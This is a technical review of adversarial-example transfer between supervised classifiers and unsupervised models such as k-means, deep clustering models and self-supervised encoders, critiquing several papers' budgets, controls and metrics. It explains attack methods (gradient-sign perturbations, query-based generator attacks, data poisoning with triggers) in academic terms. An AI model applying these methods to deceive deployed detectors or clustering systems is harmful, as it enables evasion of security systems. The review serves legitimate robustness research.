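# Adversarial transfer between supervised and unsupervised models, and the role of the sample distribution

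## Adversarial examples, transfer and models trained without labels

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, within a fixed limit on the size of the change, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or different output. Typically, it is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong class after each pixel has been shifted by an amount too small for a person to notice. The attacker computes the change using a model whose internals they can inspect. Very often, the altered photograph also misleads models that the attacker has never had access to, with different architectures and training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can use a public model to attack a private system.

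Most of the evidence on transfer comes from pairs of models trained on labelled examples. Many models now learn without labels to group data, flag unusual records, or produce general-purpose descriptions of images that other software reuses. Researchers know far less about whether attacks transfer between the two kinds of model, or how the make-up of the training data affects the vulnerability of a model trained without labels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a long review of attacks and defences, covers only supervised learning, with the unsupervised case left to later work.

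### Building the perturbation

Let x be an image, y its true label and L(x, y) the loss, the number that training drives down. The gradient of the loss with respect to x gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel alone grew brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry and moving every pixel by the same amount ε:

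x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. The perturbation budget ε is here the largest change allowed per pixel, and interpreting it requires knowing the pixel scale. A budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals eight grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

The step is simplest in logistic regression. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total determines the class. Suppose the image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight has magnitude 0.05 (some positive, some negative), and the total is +2, which corresponds to 88% confidence in the correct class. With ε = 0.1, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens every other pixel by 0.1. (This ignores that a black pixel cannot get darker.) Each change lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and all 784 together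 lower it by 3.92. The total falls to −1.92, and confidence in the correct class falls to about 13%.

If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel instead, the shifts mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The noise is the same size as the attack but has one twenty-eighth of its effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. The limit on the change to each pixel stays fixed as the number of pixels grows, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. When they attacked a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

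For logistic regression the single step is the worst perturbation the budget allows. A deep network bends, so its gradient changes as the image moves, and the iterated form recomputes the gradient after each of several small steps. In the notation of Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, the perturbation δ follows the rule

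δ ← Clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L)),

where α is the step size and Clip cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 4/255, α = 1/255 and ten steps, a pixel that moves the same way four times reaches its limit and stays there, while a pixel whose gradient changes sign can turn back. On the logistic regression above, ten small steps would end exactly where the single large one did. The common name for the procedure is projected gradient descent, and it usually begins from a random point inside the budget.

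### Why an attack on one model works on another

The surrogate is the model on which the attacker computes the perturbation, and the target is the model that receives the perturbed input. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of why perturbations transfer between models. They argued that a perturbation harms a target whenever it points even partly along the target's own gradient, and that models with the same task tend to learn similar weights. They then tested a much simpler linear classifier on images that had fooled a deep network. When both models misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Their explanation requires the models to have learned the same task, but a digit classifier and a program that sorts unlabelled digits into groups have learned different tasks.

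Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put the idea into a formula. Write g for the target's gradient at x and ĝ for the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes by about δ · g, the inner product of the two. An attacker who may move the image by a total Euclidean length ε goes along the surrogate's gradient, so that δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖. Substitution gives

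rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ the angle between the two gradients. If surrogate and target are the same model, the cosine is 1 and the rise is as large as it can be.

Suppose ε = 1 and the target's gradient has length 4. An attack computed on the target itself raises the loss by 4. An attack computed on a surrogate raises it by 2 if the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.5, and by 0.2 if the cosine is 0.05. Matching the first surrogate's result with the second would require a perturbation ten times as large, and at that size the image may look wrecked and the straight-line approximation has probably failed. Whether 0.05 counts as alignment depends on the size of the image. Two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/28, or 0.036, so 0.05 is close to chance. For a 224 × 224 colour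 photograph, the chance level is about 0.0026, so 0.05 is about nineteen times chance.

The cosine form is exact only when the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. With a per-pixel budget, the attacker uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and transfer depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, weighted by the target's sensitivity to each pixel. If the signs agree on pixels that carry 75% of the target's total sensitivity, the attack keeps half of its effect; at 52.5%, it keeps a twentieth.

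Demontis and colleagues tested this account on handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for surrogate and target, and on Android malware. Across linear classifiers, kernel machines and small neural networks, better-aligned surrogates produced perturbations that were closer to those computed on the target itself and more effective against it. Strongly regularised surrogates, whose loss varies smoothly, transferred best on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. One proposed reason for close alignment is that models rely on the same non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

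*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) refutes the strict assumption that a network is linear over the distance an attack covers. It found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the network, and that the pieces were more densely packed along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along random directions. This is weaker evidence against using the formula to rank surrogates, because the correlations that Demontis and colleagues found came from nonlinear models as well as linear ones. But the formula is unsuitable for predicting a success rate.

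The second limit concerns models trained without labels. All the classifiers in those experiments learned from labels, and the loss in the formula contains the label y. The derivation needs only a quantity that the attacker increases on the surrogate and a quantity whose increase harms the target, both changing smoothly with the input. The two can be different kinds of quantity, but the derivation gives no reason to expect a large cosine when they are, so this has to be tested by experiment. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient lengths are not comparable between different learning algorithms, so they cannot show which kind of model is more vulnerable.

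### Models that learn without labels

A learning paradigm is the kind of training signal a model receives. A supervised model is trained on samples with a label for each, while an unsupervised model is trained on the samples alone. Clustering is the oldest family of unsupervised methods, and k-means is its best-known member. The user chooses a number k, and the algorithm alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. The final means are called centroids, and a new point is assigned to the nearest one. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary data look like and scores how unusual each new input is. Many detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. They flag an input when its reconstruction differs from the original by more than a threshold.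 An attacker can try to keep a bad input under the threshold or to cause false alarms.

The remaining families are encoders: networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, for other programs to use.

- A contrastive encoder learns by pulling together the feature vectors of two altered copies of one image (cropped, recoloured) and pushing apart those of different images. Without the push, or some substitute for it, the network can collapse and give every image the same vector.
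- A masked-image encoder learns by filling in patches hidden from it.
- A diffusion encoder starts as a network trained to remove noise from images, and its internal activations serve as the feature vector.

These encoders are self-supervised, meaning they are unsupervised models with a training task made from the data themselves. The hidden patch has a correct answer that no human had to supply, whereas k-means has no correct answer for any single point. Many authors loosely call contrastive encoders "unsupervised". The distinction matters to an attacker because a self-supervised encoder comes with a differentiable loss for each sample or batch, which can replace the missing classification loss.

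An unsupervised model has no labels to correct it, so it depends heavily on the sample distribution, which is the set of inputs in the training data and their proportions. The adversarial share, η, is the fraction of training samples that an attacker or experimenter replaces with adversarial versions. Replacing samples this way is a form of poisoning, an attack on the training data rather than on the inputs the model later receives.

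Research has covered these families unevenly. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023), a systematic review, started with 5,825 search results, followed citations in both directions, and kept 86 papers. Of these, 42 concerned generative adversarial networks, which produce synthetic data, and most of that work was about the privacy of the training set. Another 25 concerned autoencoders, mainly their adversarial examples. Ten dealt with clustering, but only one of them studied adversarial examples; the others were mostly about poisoning or hiding a malicious sample inside an existing cluster. The review has no separate section on contrastive encoders. Its citation search ended in August 2022, so the counts don't reflect later work.

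### What it means to fool a model that has no labels

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Because a clustering has no correct answer to compare with, experimenters have to decide what counts as a successful attack, and their choices differ enough to change the result.

For k-means, the simplest test of whether an attack succeeds is whether the perturbed point moves to a different cluster. For any two centroids a and b, the difference between a point's squared distances to them is a linear function of the point, so a perturbation δ changes it by 2δ · (b − a). A perturbation made for a classifier therefore moves a point from a towards b only to the extent that it has a component in the direction b − a. Counting changed clusters requires no labels, but it treats every change alike, including a move between two clusters that both consist of handwritten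 4s.

Majority-vote labelling solves this problem. The experimenter uses labels only after training, to name each cluster after the most common true class among its members. A point counts as an error when it lands in a cluster with the wrong name. The naming also introduces errors. For example, a cluster of eighty 4s and twenty 9s is named "4", so its twenty 9s count as errors before any attack.

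The direct measure for an encoder is displacement, the distance between the feature vectors of the clean and the perturbed image. Different encoders' feature spaces have different scales, so raw displacements cannot be compared between them. Most studies therefore train a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted with labels on top of the frozen encoder, and count its errors. The error count is comparable with that of an ordinary classifier, but it requires labels and depends on the task chosen for the probe. A feature vector can move far parallel to the probe's boundary without causing an error, or cross the boundary with a small move.

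Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, set out to measure encoders without a probe. They first adapted the attacks. The classification loss gives way to the distance between feature vectors, which an untargeted attack increases. At the clean image that distance is zero and offers no direction to follow, so the attack starts from a slightly shifted copy. A targeted attack instead shrinks the distance to the feature vector of some other, chosen image. Their measures of the outcome are these:

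- **Universal quantile.** How far the attack moved the feature vector, ranked against the distances between random pairs of clean images. A value of 65% means that it moved farther than 65% of such pairs lie apart.
- **Relative quantile.** For a targeted attack, the distance that remains to the chosen image, as a fraction of the original distance.
- **Breakaway risk.** The probability that the attacked image ends up closer to another, randomly drawn image than to its own original.
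- **Nearest-neighbour accuracy.** The share of attacked images whose nearest clean neighbour in the whole dataset is still their own original.
- **Overlap risk.** The experimenter attacks two images towards each other and checks whether the second, after the attack, lies closer to the first one's original than the first one's own attacked version does. The risk is the share of pairs for which this happens.
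- **Adversarial margin.** The gap between those two distances, divided by the distance between the clean images. A negative margin means overlap.

They added a certified measure so that an encoder would not seem robust merely because its gradients are hidden from the attacker. The measure uses random noise instead of an attack to bound, with high probability, the region that holds at least half of an image's noisy feature vectors.

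The table gives some of their results for a supervised network (ResNet-50, read at its second-to-last layer), two contrastive encoders, and one of those encoders after further training on batches of adversarial examples made without labels. The quantiles are medians at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Measure | More robust if | ResNet-50 (supervised) | SimCLRv2 | MOCOv2 | MOCOv2, adversarially trained |
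|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile, 5 steps | lower | 98.7% | 43.7% | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | lower | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | higher | 27.4% | 36.4% | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| Breakaway risk | lower | 0.120% | 0.039% | 0.254% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | higher | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | lower | 92.5% | 45.6% | 91.8% | 0.0% |
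| Median adversarial margin | higher | −18.6% | 1.2% | −16.5% | 76.0% |

The models do not group by whether they were trained with labels. The supervised network's overlap is close to MOCOv2's and far from SimCLRv2's, and none of the six ordinary self-supervised encoders that Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested was best on every measure. The strength of the attack matters at least as much, since the ordinary models differ widely after five steps but all reach 99.9% after fifty. The breakaway risks are tiny, but each applies to a single randomly drawn rival. At a risk of 0.254%, about twenty-five of ten thousand rivals lie closer than the original.

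Petrov and Kwiatkowska also tried an attack that a real adversary might want to use. They altered images of cats so that their feature vectors resembled those of dogs, or the reverse, and checked whether a linear probe misclassified them. After fifty steps, it did so in 76.4% of cases with ordinary MOCOv2 and in 71.9% with the adversarially trained version in the table, even though adversarial training had cut the overlap risk from 91.8% to zero. They note that a person could see the distortions in the images that succeeded against the adversarially trained version. Even so, a good score on the label-free measures is weak evidence that a particular classifier built on the encoder is robust.

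### Controls for a claim of transfer

Suppose a perturbation computed on one model changes the output of another. Before anyone credits shared weaknesses, some duller explanations have to go.

To test transfer, an attack must first work on its own surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran seven attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 against three other image classifiers. When one of these attacks had to produce a specific wrong class at ε = 4/255, its success rate was 0.0% on the surrogate and 0.0% on the targets. We can't infer anything about the targets from this result, because there was no working attack to transfer.

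Testing at a single budget can also make transfer look too strong. At ε = 16/255, a common choice in this literature, the best of the seven attacks fooled the other classifiers 71.9% of the time on average. At 4/255 that average fell to 14.3%, while success on the surrogate fell only from 99.8% to 96.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that large budgets overstate transfer, because a heavy enough distortion lowers any model's accuracy whether or not the models share a weakness. However, a smaller budget also weakens the effect of a direction the models do share, as the formula above implies, so the drop alone doesn't show how much of the transfer at 16/255 came from heavy distortion and how much from a shared weakness. Readers can't separate the two effects from results at 16/255 alone either.

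The fooling rate's denominator also needs to be stated. Gu and colleagues calculate the rate over only the examples that fooled the surrogate, whereas Wang and colleagues count all test images. If 200 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate and 100 of those also fool the target, the first method gives 50% and the second 10%. Wang and colleagues also test only on images that every model classified correctly before the attack, so that existing errors are not counted as successful attacks. This precaution matters even more with majority-vote labels, where errors on clean images are common.

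Their protocol does not include a control with random noise of equal size, which may be the most important control for models without labels. Almost any perturbation will move a point near the border between two clusters into the other cluster. If 30% of points change cluster under a transferred attack and 25% do so under noise, the attack's direction accounts for about five percentage points. The noise has to match the attack in length as well as in its per-pixel limit. Moving each pixel by +ε or −ε at random matches a fast-gradient-sign perturbation in both, but noise spread evenly between −ε and ε is about 58% as long, so comparing the attack with it overstates the effect of the attack's direction.

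## Clustering attacked through an image classifier

In *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means*, Omari, Kim and Montague (2024) directly tested transfer from a supervised model to an unsupervised one. Their surrogate was a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained with labels on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and their target was k-means. They computed perturbations on the network, gave the altered images to k-means, and counted how many landed in a cluster of the right class.

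The experiments used two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale, in ten classes. Fashion-MNIST has the same format, but its classes are kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. The perturbations for both datasets came from the network trained on digits, which had no further training on clothing.

On clean test images, k-means had an accuracy of about 92% on MNIST and 79% on Fashion-MNIST. On attacked images, its accuracy was about 43% and 38%. These averages over 30 runs come from the weakest setting of an adversarial training procedure that mixes perturbed images into the training data, so k-means fitted only to clean images would probably do slightly worse under attack.

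The number of clusters affects how to read these accuracies. Omari and colleagues used 856 clusters, or about 70 training images per cluster. They chose this number with the elbow method, which adds clusters until further ones hardly tighten the grouping, and named each cluster by majority vote. With 856 named clusters, k-means works much like a classifier that compares each new image with 856 labelled prototypes. An image that moves to another cluster with the same name doesn't count as an error, so the fall in accuracy understates how many images changed cluster.

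### When a perturbation changes the cluster

Let x be an image, a its nearest centroid and b any other centroid. In squared distance, the image starts out farther from b than from a by ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖². A perturbation δ reduces that gap by 2δ · (b − a), because the ‖δ‖² terms cancel, so the image ends up closer to b when

δ · (b − a) > ½ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²).

The right-hand side is a fixed threshold for a given image and rival centroid. It is zero for an image on the border between the two clusters and ‖b − a‖² / 2 for an image equal to a.

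Suppose that pixel values range from 0 to 1, and that a and b differ by 0.2 at each of 300 pixels and agree everywhere else. An image a quarter of the way from a to b then has a threshold of 3. The best attack moves all 300 pixels by ε towards b. Each pixel contributes 0.2ε, for a total of 60ε, so the image reaches the border when ε = 0.05.

If the attacker gets the direction right at only 60% of those pixels, 180 pixels push towards b and 120 push away from it. The total push falls to 12ε, so the budget has to rise to 0.25. If a coin toss decides each direction, the total push has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2ε × √300, or 3.46ε. A random pattern whose push is one standard deviation above that average needs ε of about 0.87.

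At ε = 1, 158 correct directions out of 300 are enough to satisfy the inequality for a single rival centroid, and random guessing would get at least that many right about 19% of the time. With 856 clusters, there are 855 rivals, and the perturbation has to satisfy the inequality for only one of them.

Using many clusters also brings the centroids closer together. If the centroids in the example differed by 0.1 instead of 0.2, an image a quarter of the way across would have a threshold of 0.75 instead of 3, while the push would only halve. Both the best attack and the random one would then need half the budget. A clustering with many clusters is therefore easier to disturb, whether or not the attacker has a good surrogate.

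A digit classifier might find useful directions because a typical 4 differs from a typical 9 mostly in the stroke that closes the top, where both the classifier's gradient and b − a should be large. But a centroid is an average of many images, so b − a tends to vary smoothly from pixel to pixel. If the network's gradient changes sign from one pixel to the next, most of its effect along b − a cancels. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred best from surrogates with smoothly varying losses, which an ordinary deep network may not have.

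Anyone who has the centroids can measure how much the surrogate loses. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the smallest budget that takes x out of its cluster is the minimum, over all rivals b, of

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖₁),

where ‖b − a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Restricting the minimum to clusters with a different name gives the budget for a counted error. Omari and colleagues report no such direct attack, so there is no figure for how close the transferred perturbation came to the best one.

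### What a budget of 1 allows

Omari and colleagues attacked the test images with the iterated fast gradient sign method at ε = 1 and a step size of ε/4. They describe the pixels as "0 to 255 normalised", which is ambiguous. If the values ran from 0 to 255, an ε of 1 would change each pixel by at most one grey level. With pixels rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that would move a 784-pixel image by a Euclidean distance of at most 28/255, or 0.11, and it would be surprising if so small a change halved the accuracy. This reading also fits poorly with their training schedule, which raises ε in forty equal steps from 1/40 to 1, because an ordinary image file cannot store a change of a fortieth of a grey level.

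The scale is more likely 0 to 1, where a budget of 1 lets the attacker set every pixel to any value and so turn any image into any other, such as a 4 into a 9. "Normalised" could also mean divided by the standard deviation of the pixel values. For MNIST, the budget would then be about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is still large.

Budgets are usually larger for MNIST than for photographs, because the digits are bright strokes on black, but Goodfellow and colleagues still used only 0.25. For photographs, *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) used 4/255 for untargeted attacks, about one sixty-fourth of the full range. A loss of accuracy at ε = 1 is therefore almost no evidence about whether small changes transfer from a classifier to k-means. They might, since the geometry above allows it at 0.05 or 0.25, but the experiment did not test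 those budgets.

Omari and colleagues report no control with random noise of equal size, but at ε = 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the result of one such control can be worked out without an experiment. Adding +1 or −1 to each pixel at random and clipping the result to the valid range makes every pixel pure black or pure white with equal probability, whatever its original value. This erases the digit, so k-means can do no better than about 10% accuracy. The transferred perturbation left accuracy at 43%, so it did less damage than random noise that uses the whole budget.

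This comparison is biased against the attack, because an iterated attack can move a pixel up in one step and down in the next, so many pixels may finish well short of the limit. A fair control would match the actual length of the perturbations, which the paper doesn't report. If that length was modest, the direction of the perturbation could explain the effect on k-means. If it was close to the maximum, the surviving 43% would suggest that the direction was rather ineffective. The result shows that images altered using the classifier disrupt k-means, but it can't show that the classifier was needed.

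### Clothing scored as digits

The attack on Fashion-MNIST has a further problem. The surrogate's loss needs a label, and Omari and colleagues used the true ones. Fashion-MNIST numbers its classes from 0 to 9, and trousers are class 1, but in the digit network label 1 stands for the digit 1. Raising the loss on a picture of trousers therefore makes the network less likely to classify it as a handwritten 1, which has nothing to do with whether it looks like trousers.

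It is also unclear what success on the surrogate would mean here. None of the digit network's classes is correct for a boot, and if the network classified a boot as a 3, its loss against the label 9 was already high before the attack. According to the paper, a surrogate should approximate the target and its outputs should correspond to the target's, but the digit network doesn't meet that condition on clothing.

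Yet the attack worked about equally well on both datasets. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 92% to 43%, a net loss of 53% of the images that k-means had got right. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 79% to 38%, a net loss of 52%. Omari and colleagues treat the similarity as a surprising case of transfer between datasets. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that what the network had learned about digits contributed much on MNIST, since the attack did about the same proportional damage on Fashion-MNIST, where that learning wasn't relevant. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the Fashion-MNIST clusters may be closer together and easier to disturb, which could make up for a weaker attack.

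A more generous explanation is that a network trained on digits becomes sensitive to edges and strokes, and clothing has edges too. Even with a meaningless label, its gradient would then concentrate changes in areas that are informative in many kinds of images. This would be real transfer, but of general image structure rather than class features. Repeating the attack with an untrained ResNet-18 would help distinguish the two explanations. If random weights produced equally harmful perturbations, neither learned digit features nor learned edge features would explain the result. Shuffling the clothing labels would show whether the labels matter.

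### Attacks on deep clustering models

K-means compares raw pixels, which works poorly for sorting colour photographs. *Improving Unsupervised Image Clustering With Robust Learning* (Park, Han et al., 2020) reports that k-means reached 22.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. SCAN, a deep clustering model, reached 88.7%. A deep clustering model is trained without labels, but it passes the image through a neural network and outputs a probability for each cluster, much as a classifier does for each class.

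Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attacked six of these models without a supervised surrogate. Their attacker knows the dataset and can query the model for its cluster probabilities, but doesn't know which model it is. A generator network proposes a perturbation G(x) for each image. Writing C for the model's vector of cluster probabilities, the training of the generator tries to make

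‖C(x) − C(x + G(x))‖

as large as possible, with a penalty on perturbations whose Euclidean length exceeds a limit. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered images from originals, and the generator also has to fool it, which keeps the altered images realistic. No label enters this objective. It assumes only that the model's original clustering was mostly right, so that moving an image away from its first assignment usually produces an error.

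Training the generator took between 2,150 and 11,360 queries, depending on the model and the dataset. Each query is a batch of 256 images, so even the attack with the fewest queries used more than 550,000 images, counting repeats, though Chhabra and colleagues call the number of queries minimal. Once trained, the generator can perturb new images of the same kind without further queries.

Chhabra and colleagues match each cluster to a different class, in the way that gives the highest accuracy, whereas the majority vote used for k-means can give two clusters the same class. They also report normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the classes and 1 when they reproduce them exactly. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of SPICE, the best of the six models, from 92% to 36% and its NMI from 0.85 to 0.23. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, SPICE's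 accuracy fell from 94% to 16%. The attack typically pushed most images into a few clusters. SPICE put most of the attacked STL-10 images in its "cat" cluster.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. The per-value limit is the largest change to any one colour value in the attack built against that model. The last column gives the range of accuracies when the perturbations came from the other five models.

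| Target | Per-value limit, own attack | Clean | Own attack | Attacks built on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.03 | 79% | 10% | 79% |
| MiCE | 0.10 | 83% | 44% | 39–47% |
| NNM | 0.30 | 84% | 41% | 56–63% |
| SCAN | 0.20 | 82% | 48% | 48–65% |
| SPICE | 0.22 | 92% | 36% | 67–91% |
| RUC | 0.25 | 90% | 33% | 55–90% |

Chhabra and colleagues judge the overall transfer to be high, with an exception between CC and SPICE that they leave unexplained. According to their supplement, the attack built on CC changes each value by at most 0.03. It leaves SPICE at 91% accuracy, perhaps because the perturbation is so small. Small size can't explain why SPICE's perturbations leave CC at its clean accuracy of 79%, since they are about seven times as large per value, if both models use the same pixel scale. All five attacks built on other models also leave CC at its clean accuracy, although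 the small attack built on CC itself ruins its accuracy. This is the clearest sign in the study that a perturbation's direction matters and that deep clustering models don't always share the harmful directions.

MiCE shows the opposite pattern. Every outside attack leaves it at 39–47%, whether the per-value limit is 0.03 or 0.30, and its own attack leaves it at 44%. Because the damage depends so little on the attack's source or size, MiCE seems to be fragile in general. A control with random noise would have settled this, but the transfer tests only compare one model's perturbations with another's.

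The transfer results for STL-10 are less reliable. Under perturbations from MiCE, SPICE has an accuracy of 93.6% in one matrix but an NMI of 0.317 in another. With ten equally large classes, an accuracy of 93.6% implies an NMI of at least 0.83, so the two figures can't describe the same result. Swapping source and target in the NMI matrix removes the conflict for this pair.

These perturbations are also large compared with those in other work on photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by 0.10 would give a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.10 × √3072 = 5.54, exactly the length reported for the attack on MiCE. The attack therefore changed nearly every value by as much as it could. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.10 is about 26/255, and SPICE's limit of 0.22 is about 56/255. These limits would be smaller if the figures refer to inputs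 that were already rescaled for the network. Chhabra and colleagues describe the altered images as indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye.

They also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. It returns cluster labels but no probabilities, so they trained their own CC model on a public set of faces and used it as the surrogate. Over ten random selections of 280 photographs of 28 people, the service's average NMI fell from about 0.97 to 0.62. The surrogate sorted only 18% of the clean faces correctly, and the attack lowered that to 12%. As with the digit network on clothing, a surrogate that performed poorly at the task produced perturbations that considerably worsened the target's results, and again they did not compare these perturbations with noise. How Face++ works is not public. If its face features came from training with labels, this would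 be transfer from an unsupervised surrogate to a partly supervised target.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) poisoned 10% of the training images so that a trigger in later inputs caused errors. The accuracy of the VTCC model fell from 89.4% to 28.8% on triggered images, while that of PCLC, the most robust of the three additional models tested, fell from 90.7% to 70.9%.

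### Whether supervised attacks apply to clustering

Chhabra and colleagues argue that attacks designed for classifiers don't apply to deep clustering, for two main reasons. The first is that these attacks need true labels, which the attacker in their setting doesn't have, and that cluster numbers may not match class numbers anyway. For example, a model may put dogs in cluster 3 when their class number is 5.

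The second reason remains even if the attacker uses the model's own predictions as labels. A classifier attack succeeds when the predicted label changes. Suppose four images are in clusters 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attack moves them to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every label has changed, but the images are still in four separate groups, so the NMI is still 1. If the attack moves all four to cluster 1, the NMI is 0. Chhabra and colleagues argue that their objective favours the second outcome because it pushes the whole probability vector away from its starting point.

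The generator attack was compared with SPSA, a supervised attack that estimates gradients from queries, with 400 queries for each method. On CIFAR-10, SPICE stayed at 92% when SPSA used the true labels and fell to 78% when it used the model's predictions. Under the generator attack, SPICE fell to 40%. On STL-10, SPICE fell from 94% to 89% and 90% under the two forms of SPSA and to 41% under the generator attack.

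The budgets were unequal, however. SPSA followed the rules of a public CIFAR-10 challenge, which allow a change of 8/255 per value, while the generator's limit for SPICE was 0.22, about seven times as much on a 0-to-1 scale. This may explain part of the gap, perhaps most of it. The difference between the two versions of SPSA is more informative because they had the same budget. On CIFAR-10, the attack had some effect with labels that matched SPICE's clusters, but it was useless with the true labels, whose numbers probably didn't match them. The Fashion-MNIST attack had the same label mismatch but a much larger budget, ε = 1. The failure of mismatched labels at the smaller budget adds to the suspicion that much of the Fashion-MNIST attack's effect came from the size of its budget.

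Neither objection rules out the method of Omari and colleagues. They ran the supervised attack on a classifier with its own labels, so the attack doesn't have to run on k-means, and on MNIST the number of labels matches the number of clusters. Their scoring also handles swapped clusters. They fix the cluster names after training, so if an attack exchanges the 4s and the 9s, every exchanged image counts as an error, whereas NMI would not change. Scoring with fixed names is the better measure for a deployed system that treats each cluster differently, because malware that lands in the cluster for harmless files evades detection however the other files are grouped.

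The labelled surrogate is still a strong assumption for a practical attack, and an attacker may have easier options. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) considers a k-means model that assigns computing requests to virtual machines. The attacker queries the model to reconstruct the clustering, then builds requests that overload particular machines. Borders between k-means clusters are flat, which should make this reconstruction easier than copying a deep network.

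### The claim to be first

Omari and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use a supervised model as a surrogate against an unsupervised one. Researchers had attacked clustering models before. In *Adversarial Learning for Robust Deep Clustering* (2020), Yang, Deng and colleagues studied small perturbations in the embedding space, the space of feature vectors inside the network, and trained a clustering model to resist them. The 2022 attack on Face++ used an unsupervised surrogate.

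The closest precedent is the 2020 work of Park and colleagues. Their method, RUC, treats the output of an existing clustering model as noisy labels, discards the doubtful ones and retrains the model on the rest. To test its robustness, they perturbed STL-10 images with two standard attacks on classifiers, the fast gradient sign method and a five-step iterated version of it. They report that the clustering model kept more of its accuracy under both attacks with RUC than without it. Chhabra and colleagues object that these tests assume an attacker with full access to the model and the true labels, and that they include no analysis of transfer.

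Their own attack cut RUC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 33%. Park and colleagues offer a possible reason for the discrepancy. They attribute the improved robustness mainly to label smoothing, which trains the model to give less confident answers and so shrinks the gradients available to an attacker. Smaller gradients can weaken a gradient-based attack without making harmful perturbations rarer.

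So researchers had applied supervised attack methods to clustering models more than three years before the k-means paper. But Park and colleagues don't describe using a separate classifier to generate the perturbations, and without one there is no transfer between models. Omari and colleagues' claim is therefore new relative to this work if it means that they attacked a clustering model using a separately trained classifier. But their wording covers every kind of unsupervised model, including anomaly detectors and self-supervised encoders, and the clustering literature alone can't support a claim that broad.

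## Four learning paradigms attacked through one another

The attack on k-means transferred from one learning paradigm to another, but its budget was so large that the direction of the perturbation may hardly have mattered. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a much smaller budget, 4/255 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. It compared supervised classifiers with a contrastive encoder (SimCLR), a masked-image encoder (MAE) and a diffusion encoder (DDPM), and concluded that attacks hardly transfer between paradigms. The experiments tested a well-known theory of why attacks transfer.

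### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The theory comes from Ilyas et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number. Take two classes with the labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful if its value agrees with the label on average over the data:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has picked the worst allowed perturbation δ for every image:

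E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some positive ρ but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It correlates with the label in ordinary images, but an attack can reverse that correlation.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget ε. In the logistic regression used earlier to explain the fast gradient sign method, an attack at ε = 0.1 changed a total of +2 to −1.92. If the total is on the correct side of zero by an average of 2, it is a non-robust feature at that budget. At ε = 0.05, the worst case is 2 − 1.96 = 0.04, so the same feature is barely robust.

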